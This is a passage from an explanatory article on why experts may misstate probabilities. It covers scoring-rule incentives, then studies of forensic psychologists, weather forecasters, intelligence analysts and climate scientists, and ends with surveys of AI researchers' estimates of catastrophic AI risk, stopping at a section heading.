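The second model covers forecasts that undermine themselves. Voters may stay at home if they hear that their candidate is almost certain to win, so a forecast near 0% or 100% pulls the actual probability toward 50%. With a starting probability of 10%, Chan's formula implies that a forecast of about 22% would be correct once everyone had heard it. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors, who also study such forecasts, call this a fixed point. The forecaster scores best by saying about 30%, which leaves the actual probability at about 17%. It is not obvious which figure an honest forecaster should give, because she believed 10% before she spoke but knows that a forecast of 10% will be wrong.

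Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes it best for the expert to state the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Fines for misreporting reduce the distortion but do not remove it. In the models, a fixed salary does work when combined with audits that are more likely to catch larger misstatements. Chan acknowledges that the audit is a strong assumption, because an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability.

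### Stakes in the event itself

An expert may gain or lose from the event even if her estimate influences nothing. An engineer who owns a house below the dam will be poorer if it fails, whatever she tells the official. If an extra pound is always worth the same to her, this potential loss does not affect her answer. But most people value an extra pound more when they are poorer, and by overstating the chance of failure she can arrange for the score to pay her more if the dam fails and less if it holds.

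Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that a forecaster gets her best report by multiplying her credence in each outcome by the value to her of an extra pound in that outcome, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If an extra pound would be worth twice as much to the engineer after a failure, her 10% credence in failure counts double, and she states 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The higher estimate in effect insures her house, because it earns her a larger payment if the failure happens.

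A forecaster with no house or other stake in the outcome will still distort her answer if she dislikes risk. An honest answer of 10% would earn her much more if the dam held than if it failed. An extra pound would therefore be worth more to her after a failure, so she moves her answer toward 50%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can mislead a decision maker more seriously. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a firm that takes such reports at face value may rate a project higher when the forecaster is privately more pessimistic about it.

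"Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities", by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), analyses three ways to elicit a probability: scores, contract prices and lotteries. In the lottery method, the expert compares winning a prize if the dam fails with winning the same prize at a known probability, and states the probability at which she would be indifferent. All three methods reveal her credence if each extra pound is worth the same to her. If its value varies, the lottery still works as long as she has no stake in the event, but scores and contract prices work only in the limit as the payments shrink toward zero. If its value varies and she also has a stake, all three can fail.

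Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how much a stake in the outcome matters in an experiment with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, most of them university students. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with known probabilities from 3% to 90%, participants chose from a table of payments based on the Brier score. A choice could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. In two versions of the experiment, participants also received a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one and 8,000 in the other.

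Someone who dislikes risk should respond to the bonus by stating a lower probability, because the bonus already makes her better off if the event happens. According to the theory, the smaller bonus should make people understate every probability above 25%, and the larger bonus should make them understate every probability. Reports fell for most events with probabilities above 25%, and generally fell further with the larger bonus, but by less than the theory predicted. For the least likely events, the bonus made no obvious difference.

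Paying more may not solve the problem. When Armantier and Treich multiplied all the payments by ten, making the largest slightly more than a graduate's average starting monthly salary, answers moved further from the true probabilities. When the large payments were only hypothetical, answers were less biased but more erratic. In another version, participants could bet some of their money on the event. They tended to bet heavily on likely events but state lower probabilities for them than people who could not bet, as if they were using the score to insure the bet.

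Some of the distortion was not strategic. Even without a bonus, people overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, especially when the odds were harder to work out. But that cannot explain why the bonus lowered their answers, since the dice were the same with and without it. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people adjust the probabilities they report when they have a financial stake in an event, at least when the payments are large for them and the stake is obvious.

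### Money after a catastrophe

A house below the dam gives the engineer a reason to overstate the risk, because she would need the money after a failure. If she would not be alive to spend it, her reason runs the other way. Let *w* be the value of a pound to her if the catastrophe happens, compared with its value if it does not. The same rule gives her best report as

*r* = *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*).

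With a credence of 20% and *w* = 0.1, this is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. The table shows her best report for other values.

| Credence | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 0 |

The formula holds for every proper scoring rule, as long as *w* does not depend on the payment. It also gives the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract on the event. An observer who knew *w* could calculate her credence from her answer, unless *w* were zero. If *w* is zero, everyone who is not certain of extinction does best to say that it is impossible. Contracts on human extinction could therefore trade close to zero even if all the traders thought extinction was a serious risk.

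Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue that betting odds reveal a credence only if money is worth the same in every outcome. Seidenfeld's example of the forecaster who prefers to pay her penalty in euros illustrates the problem. An observer who sees only that someone bets as if extinction had a 2.4% chance can't tell whether she has a credence of 2.4% and values money equally in both outcomes, or a credence of 20% and values it a tenth as much after a catastrophe. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows every choice she would make between such bets.

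Tsakas proposes an extra question that would show the direction of the error, though not its size. Suppose a Democrat has stated the probability that her party's candidate will win, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy with chances to win a fixed prize. The researcher then offers her a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings her the prize and a donation to the campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. The donation makes a victory more likely, so if she values the prize more after a victory, she will want the two together and choose the first toss. The same preference would have led her to overstate the chance of victory. If she chooses the second toss, she has understated it. The method requires an action that the researcher is willing to take and that everyone agrees would change the probability.

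### A bet that pays the worried party first

An ordinary bet is useless to someone who thinks the world will end, since she can't collect if she is right. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The probability of the world ending that Yudkowsky's terms imply depends on how much he valued having the money for 13 years. If he placed no value on that, he would have to put the probability at 50% or more, or he would expect to pay back more than he had received. More generally, if *p* is the probability and a dollar in 2030 is worth *d* to him in 2017, ignoring inflation, he breaks even when 100 = (1 − *p*) × 200*d*. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, *p* is about 35%. At 4% it is about 17%.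 At 5.5% the $100 would grow to about $200 by 2030, so the deal would be worth taking even for someone who was certain the world would not end.

The bet therefore gives at best a lower limit for Yudkowsky's credence, and only to someone who knows how he values future money. It gives an upper limit for Caplan's, which also depends on whether he trusted Yudkowsky to pay. The bet does not prove that they disagreed, because if both put the risk at 10%, a borrower who discounts future money at 7% a year and a lender satisfied with 3% would both gain from these terms. With only $100 at stake, either of them may also have cared more about making a public commitment than about the money.

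### Contests between forecasters

Forecasting contests often give a prize to whoever has the best total score. This makes a proper scoring rule improper, because each contestant now wants to beat the others rather than get the best expected score.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) begins with two contestants forecasting a single event. Suppose the engineer knows that the dam has a 10% chance of failing, and her rival knows nothing and would honestly say 50%. In equilibrium, she says 0%, and he says 0% half the time and 100% the other half. She then wins 70% of the time. If she said 10% while he kept guessing this way, she would win only half the time, because whenever he said 0% he would win unless the dam failed. Guessing makes sense for him too, since an honest 50% would win only if the dam failed.

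Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to win a contest have a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues show that the problem does not always fade as contests cover more events and luck matters less, contrary to what many people assumed. A forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to hedge by moving her numbers toward her rivals'.

Suppose a contest covers 32 events. For each one, the engineer knows which of two results has a 70% chance, while her rivals all say 50%. If she states 70% every time, she beats them only if more than 60% of the events go the way she expects. If she states 60%, she needs only more than 55%. This worsens her expected score but raises her chance of winning from about 87% to 97%. A rival who suspects that he knows less than she does has the opposite incentive. He can win only with an unusually good score, so he should gamble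 on more extreme probabilities.

Monroe and colleagues prove that the leader can still have a reason to hedge no matter how many events there are. If each event's more likely result has a 90% chance and there are at least 32 events, she does better by saying 70% than by staying within about four points of the truth. But she has very little to gain by hedging, because against rivals who say 50%, she would win about 99.9% of the time with honest forecasts. A small preference for honesty would therefore be enough to keep her from hedging.

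They also find that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each thinks he or she could win and neither can predict the other's numbers well. This is more likely in a contest with a moderate number of events, before a large difference in skill has had time to show. Some winners of real contests have reported more extreme probabilities to improve their chances. An organizer who wants to know what contestants believe could instead pay each of them based on their own score. Contestants would then have no reason to think about rivals, but they could still have a stake in the events themselves.

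## What studies of court experts, forecasters and climate scientists found

Few experts are paid for accuracy. A court expert collects a fee from one side of a case, and a television forecaster works for a company that needs viewers. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists answer to officials and a public who may remember their worst mistakes. All of them could have a reason to shade their estimates. It is hard to tell whether they do, because researchers usually see only the stated probability and sometimes the outcome.

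### Court experts

American prosecutors and defence lawyers often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the assessments tend to favour the side that paid for them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible explanations. Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may start to favour a side after it hires them, which the researchers call adversarial allegiance. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using court records, so Murrie, Boccaccini and their colleagues staged a case.

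Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment tools if they would return to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 people who signed up, 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer told them they would be assessing sex offenders whom a state might detain after their prison sentences. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence, and talked to them for about 15 minutes. They all scored the same three real files, and only four of them guessed that the case was not genuine.

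One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which an evaluator judges traits such as lack of remorse and gives a score from 0 to 40. The other was the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement because it relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. On all three files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave checklist scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if opposed in court, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3%. The Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less.

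*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a gap of up to 0.85 standard deviations between the average scores of prosecution and defence experts, which is a large effect. If both groups' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if sides made no difference.

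Selection cannot explain this result. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the two groups should have had similar mixes of harsh and lenient evaluators before the lawyer spoke. The ten people who dropped out did so before learning which side they would work for, so their absence could not have biased the groups either.

Random assignment does not show whether the experts believed their scores. An expert who wrote 28 might have privately thought 25 was right and raised the score to please the lawyer, or might have read the file looking for signs of psychopathy and sincerely arrived at 28. Cain and colleagues could tell the difference in their coin-jar experiment because they also had the advisers' own estimates, but Murrie and colleagues had only the reported scores.

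Some clues suggest the scores were sincere. The lawyer paid for each file whatever the score, although an expert might have hoped that a helpful score would bring more work. When the researchers later showed participants how their scores compared, most attributed the bias to other people. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie and Boccaccini call this a blind spot. It suggests motivated belief, but experts who had knowingly shaded their scores would also have had a reason to deny being biased.

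Experts also choose how to convert a score on either tool into a probability. An evaluator who uses the Static-99R compares the offender with a group of past offenders who had the same score, and reports how many of them reoffended. Chevalier and colleagues asked evaluators how they do this, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes the answers. Defence evaluators were more likely to favour reoffending rates from routine samples over five years, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour rates from high-risk samples over ten years. Two experts who agree on the score can therefore give the court very different probabilities, each taken from a published table. Defence evaluators were also more likely to report how uncertain the figures were. The study grouped evaluators by the side that usually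 hired them, so selection may account for some of these differences.

Neal looked for selection directly by asking forensic psychologists which death-penalty cases they would accept. Of the 206 whose answers she analysed, 140 would work for either side or the court, 42 would refuse all such cases and 6 would work only for the court. The other 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly, averaging 2.0 on a scale of support from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for anyone.

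This shows that experts select themselves to some extent, but the effect on the two pools is small. The 158 people willing to work for the defence have an average support score of about 3.2, and the 140 willing to work for the prosecution average 3.3. Lawyers could widen that gap by seeking out the most committed opponents of the death penalty. Neal's survey also measured attitudes to punishment, which might or might not affect a risk score.

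A more recent experiment found allegiance in the experts' reasons but not in their conclusions. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each, at random, that the defence, the court or the alleged victim's side had retained them. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the child's statement, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim's side. More than half the participants were students, and they took part online for a small voucher, so they may have felt less loyalty than Murrie's experts. The sample was also too small to rule out a slight effect on the ratings.

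### Weather forecasters

Researchers can check rain forecasts by comparing thousands of stated probabilities with what happened. Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains about 20% of the time when the forecaster says 20%, about 70% of the time when she says 70%, and so on. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States from the website of the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster.

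The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated, but its lower ones were not. The channel gave a 20% chance 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those days. Across all the same-day forecasts, the average stated probability was 23.2%, while rain fell 18.0% of the time.

The usual explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver making this argument. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that the company would probably be in trouble if its forecasts had no such bias. Rose was in a position to know, so his remark is unusually direct evidence of a motive, but it is not evidence that individual forecasters entered numbers they disbelieved.

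Bickel and Kim, who also worked closely with Rose, have a different explanation. The company's forecasters changed only the verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the underlying probabilities as little as possible to fit it. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, and it seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore believe the chance of rain was 5%, choose an accurate description and still publish 20%.

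The simplest version of the resentment story does not fit the pattern of errors. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimize her Brier loss but minds an error on a rainy day *w* times as much as the same error on a dry one. Her best forecast is *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*), the same formula as for an expert who values money differently after a catastrophe. If she says 20% when her credence is 5.5%, *w* must be about 4.3. With that weight, she would say 40% when her credence was only about 13%. But it rained on about 40% of the days when the Weather Channel said 40%, so no single weight fits both forecasts.

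Viewers may still get angry only if the forecast sounded dry, which would give the company a reason to inflate only the low probabilities. Both explanations could also be true, since a company may be slow to fix a program whose errors please its customers.

If concern about picnics causes the bias, it should be worse in summer, and in Bickel and Kim's data it was. Same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 8.6 percentage points from April to September, compared with 2.9 points in the rest of the year. But Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, found a different pattern in a much larger set of forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were only 0.6 points too high on average in the warm months and 3.2 points too high in the cool ones, and its forecasts for three to seven days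 ahead were two to five points too low in both seasons. These results show that the Weather Channel did not consistently overstate the chance of rain, but the bias at 20% may have remained, because the study did not examine same-day forecasts and an average can hide errors at the low end.

Bickel and colleagues also examined forecasts from the National Weather Service, a public agency that does not depend on viewers for revenue. Its forecasts were too low on average, by 1.7 to 6.0 points depending on the season and how far ahead they were made. This seems to support the commercial explanation, but the agency's website did not display probabilities of 0% and rarely displayed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as 0%, which would make the agency's average look too low if it had privately put some of those chances at 10%.

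The Weather Channel also avoided saying 50%. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) quotes Silver's explanation that the company changed 50% to 40% or 60% because 50% might seem wishy-washy to customers. In Bickel and Kim's data, forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 50% chance 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. Human forecasters rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so the avoidance must have come from the computer system. If someone programmed it to please customers, the company was misstating its own best estimate, even though nobody shaded any particular day's forecast.

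### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have a more demanding audience, which can end their careers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian unit's intelligence reports, covering about six years, with what later happened. The forecasts were well calibrated and usually distinguished events that happened from events that did not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. In an article for Policy Options, the researchers explain that the small remaining errors mostly reflected underconfidence, meaning that the stated probabilities were too close to 50%.

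Underconfidence throughout the scale would not result from officials blaming an analyst more for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm, although people often explain such caution this way. Uneven blame pushes every estimate in the same direction. If an analyst minds errors four times as much when the event happens, the formula for the rain forecasts turns a credence of 10% into a report of 31%, which is too close to 50%, and a credence of 90% into a report of 97%, which is too far from it.

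Blame pulls both high and low estimates toward the middle only if it rises steeply with the analyst's confidence, whichever way she is wrong. For example, she may be embarrassed if a 75% forecast fails but face an inquiry if a 99% forecast does. If blame grows with the cube of the error instead of the square, an analyst who wants to minimize her expected blame would report 25% when she believes the probability is 10%, and 75% when she believes it is 90%. Related work by Mandel and others fits this explanation. It found that underconfidence was greatest where analysts probably faced the most pressure to account for their judgements.

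In Policy Options, the researchers offer a less strategic explanation for the underconfidence. They consider it unsurprising because it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right. Someone whose forecasts come true 95% of the time can overstate her accuracy by five percentage points at most, but can understate it by much more. An analyst who doesn't realise how easy her questions are will look underconfident even if she reports exactly what she believes.

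The selection of questions, rather than people, can also make analysts look cautious or accurate. Analysts mostly write about subjects they know, and researchers can score only forecasts that turn out clearly right or wrong. If these forecasts are easier than average, the analysts' underconfidence may not extend to harder questions, where people who state high probabilities have more room to be overconfident.

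### Climate scientists

For decades, critics have publicly accused climate scientists of exaggerating. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that the scientists' predictions have tended to understate climate change, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint, dispassion and moderation, and so hesitate to publish results that sound dramatic. Fear of being called alarmist would make them more reluctant.

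Their main evidence is that some effects of warming have turned out worse than predicted, particularly in the physical-science volumes of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For example, according to the French-language news site Pieuvre, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that seas had risen faster than two of the previous three IPCC reports had projected. A 2009 review of hundreds of studies identified several subjects on which scientists had underestimated change, and none on which they had overestimated it.

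Brysse and colleagues also discuss predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ice sheet case shows that a group can publish a low number without anyone misreporting what they believe. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but that range excluded any future rapid changes in how ice flows, because scientists did not yet understand them well enough. A reader who overlooked the exclusion would underestimate the risk, but the IPCC stated it openly, so this does not fit the definition of shading. The IPCC might have left the process out because it feared sounding alarmist, or because it had no defensible number to put in.

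The record is different for warming itself. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg rejects the idea that the field completely underestimated the pace of climate change, and says scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate.

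This is a problem for the theory that timidity generally lowers scientists' estimates. Opponents of climate policy have attacked global temperature projections most, so fear of those opponents should have lowered these projections more than the others. A defender of Brysse and colleagues could answer that temperature projections come from a model, which leaves little room for timidity, whereas ice sheet forecasts depend on judgement. But ice sheets were also much harder to model, so scientists were more likely to make honest mistakes about them. Larger errors for ice than for temperature would fit either explanation.

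A count of underestimates can mislead because errors about sea level, ice and ocean heat are related, so several low projections may reflect one mistake. People who set out to illustrate a pattern are also likely to choose cases that fit, though Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some overpredictions, which they consider less common. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that climate scientists are systematically alarmist, but nobody recorded what the scientists privately believed when they published lower figures.

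In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue that the arguments of people who deny or play down climate change have influenced the language of scientists who know those arguments to be false. They propose three mechanisms. In stereotype threat, a scientist worries about confirming the stereotype of the alarmist and becomes too cautious. In pluralistic ignorance, a vocal minority leads people to misjudge what most others think. In the third-person effect, people assume that a message sways others more than themselves.

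Lewandowsky and his co-authors use the example of the "hiatus", a period of slower surface warming that began around 1998 and that opponents of climate policy presented as a sign that warming had stopped. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, they examined more than 40 scientific studies of the slowdown. They thought scientists had adopted their opponents' framing by treating the slowdown as an event that needed a special explanation. University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community* quotes a comment that scientists had "inadvertently" let contrarian claims frame their language, which would not be shading if they did it without realising.

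Climate scientists disagreed about the paper. In *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky quotes Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, who said the results struck a chord with him. Lewandowsky also replies to a long critique by Richard Betts, who headed work on climate impacts at the UK Met Office. One difficulty for the theory is that scientists had their own reasons to study the slowdown. They could learn from it how heat moves between the air and the oceans, and how far temperatures can depart from a trend for a decade. One would therefore expect many papers on the subject whether scientists were curious, intimidated or both.

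Even if scientists overstated their uncertainty, they did not necessarily understate the danger. Suppose a scientist expects 3 degrees of warming and her uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. She gives warming above 4.5 degrees a probability of about 0.1%. If she doubles the standard deviation to seem less dogmatic, that probability rises to about 7%. Lewandowsky similarly says in *Seepage*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that greater uncertainty should make people worry more about climate change. But listeners may take a wider range as an admission that scientists do not know, and so worry less and decide to wait, even though the wider range implies a higher probability of disaster.

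### Comparing the four groups

| Group | Direction of the error | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court experts | Toward the side that hired them | About 3 points on a 40-point checklist | Experts assigned to opposite sides at random |
| Weather Channel, same-day forecasts of 20% | Too high | 14.5 percentage points | Forecasts and rainfall |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Toward 50% | Small | Forecasts and events |
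| Climate scientists | Too low for some effects, about right for warming | No common measure | Selected projections and observations |

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare. Three points on a psychopathy checklist matter a great deal if they raise an offender's score past 30, the usual cutoff for high psychopathy, but hardly at all if they raise it from 12 to 15. The error in the rain forecasts is much larger than the analysts' underconfidence, but it affects only one part of the scale. Forecasting 20% instead of 5.5% also adds only 0.021 to a forecaster's expected loss under the Brier score.

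Among these studies, the experiment by Murrie and colleagues gives the strongest evidence of a causal effect, because only the lawyer's story differed between the two groups. Otzipka and Volbert also assigned sides at random, but found an effect only on how people weighed the evidence. Bickel and Kim precisely measured the error in low rain forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes did the same for intelligence forecasts, but neither pair could compare similar forecasters who expected different reactions from their users. Their data therefore cannot show whether the audience caused the errors. The climate evidence is weaker still, because it depends on which projections one counts.

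The explanation from blame, as people usually tell it, is also too flexible. Weather forecasters supposedly overstate the chance of rain because users punish them for missing it, and climate scientists supposedly understate danger because critics punish them for raising alarms. Both stories are plausible, but if the errors had gone the other way, someone could just as easily have said that forecasters feared blame for cancelled picnics and that climate scientists feared blame for playing down a disaster. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to establish which mistake the experts feared more before looking at the direction of their errors.

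## Surveys, tournaments and public statements on AI risk

Nobody can yet check estimates of the danger from advanced AI against outcomes, as researchers did with rain forecasts. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though they define the catastrophe differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Observers who suspect that such numbers are shaded disagree about the direction.

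### Arguments about motives

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, have an obvious reason to overstate the risk, because their funding and influence depend on other people taking it seriously. Critics have made a version of this argument about AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some of the project's money comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Some researchers suspect that this funding influenced the survey's questions. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that she has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

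Some of the people most worried about AI complain that others in the field understate their concerns in public. In a 2023 essay titled "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described people who privately wanted progress toward human-level AI to stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible, because they feared losing credibility if they sounded extreme. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger" (2025) that experts should state their fears plainly, because listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker does not seem embarrassed by it. All three want much stronger limits on AI, so they may be too ready to believe that their colleagues secretly agree with them.

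Both complaints could be true of the same person, who might give a funder a high number and a minister a low one.

Executives at AI companies also have reasons to shade their estimates in either direction. A high number makes their product sound powerful and may support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while a low number may keep regulators away. Their employees depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with AI company staff in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

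Sceptical academics may fear that talk of extinction will lead to restrictions on research or distract from present harms, which gives them a reason to state low probabilities or none at all. Professional forecasters earn their reputations on questions that are resolved within a few years. Understating the risk of extinction is unlikely to damage a forecaster's reputation, because she will probably look right, and nobody would survive to judge her if extinction happened.

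All of these are arguments about motive, and none of them is evidence that anyone misreported a credence.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. As she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, since 2023 her team has tried to write to everyone who published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, about 20,000 people. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to be accurate or to favour a particular number.

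In 2016 AI Impacts asked what long-run effect machines that outperform humans at every task would have on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, as 5%. Later surveys repeated the question and added another about humanity's extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent sees one of three versions of the added question, chosen at random. One covers any such outcome caused by future AI advances, another covers only outcomes caused by humans being unable to control AI, and the third covers only outcomes within 100 years.

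In 2023 the median was 5% for the "extremely bad" question and for two versions of the other question. It was 10% for the version about losing control, even though losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a catastrophe. In their journal article on the survey, Korzekwa and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording.

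AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team combined all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

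Opinion may have changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half. In the combined 2024 sample, the median would have fallen below 10% if about fifteen people had said 5% instead of 10%. A little shading by a few respondents could therefore change the median, but so could a small change in who replied.

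### People who decline to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He responded to the anticipated use of the numbers by withholding his answers and explaining why, rather than by shading them.

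Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought the questions encouraged people to speculate about extinction without explaining how it would happen, and that others were using such speculation to distract from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face did not reply to her invitation because she generally ignores strangers who ask her to do more work, not because of how anyone would use the results. She also suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

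In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people who had not responded gave a reason. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". This is direct evidence that some experts think about who will use their answers, but 12 responses are too few to show how many do.

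Grace mentions a very small informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain about 10% of the refusals, and considers even that figure unlikely. Even 10% would not have changed the 2023 result much. About 85% of those invited did not respond, so people who avoided the survey because of their opinions would have been about 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have given very low answers, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who took part, the overall median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. The second assumption matters more, because nobody knows what the other non-respondents think.

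People who worry about AI may be especially likely to take part in the survey. Grace says safety researchers are often enthusiastic about it, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median answer of 5%. This is good evidence that the result is not due to large numbers of committed safety researchers taking part, though it cannot show whether respondents shaded their answers.

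Grace came close to testing the effect of the survey's sponsor. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, or no logo. Response rates were similar, at 8% to 9%. She was trying to get more replies rather than run a careful experiment, and she compared only response rates. To detect shading, she would have had to tell randomly chosen groups that different people would use their answers, then compare the probabilities each group gave.

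Some well-known experts refuse to give a p(doom). LeCun has declined to state an exact figure, but has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Yudkowsky offered numbers in his bet about the Mathematical Olympiad, but he rejects a percentage for extinction, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He argues instead that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. A list of published p(doom)s may therefore leave out people at both extremes. Refusing to give a number also prevents opponents from quoting it, but LeCun and Yudkowsky can hardly be hiding their views, since they have stated them so clearly.

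### Surveys with safety researchers

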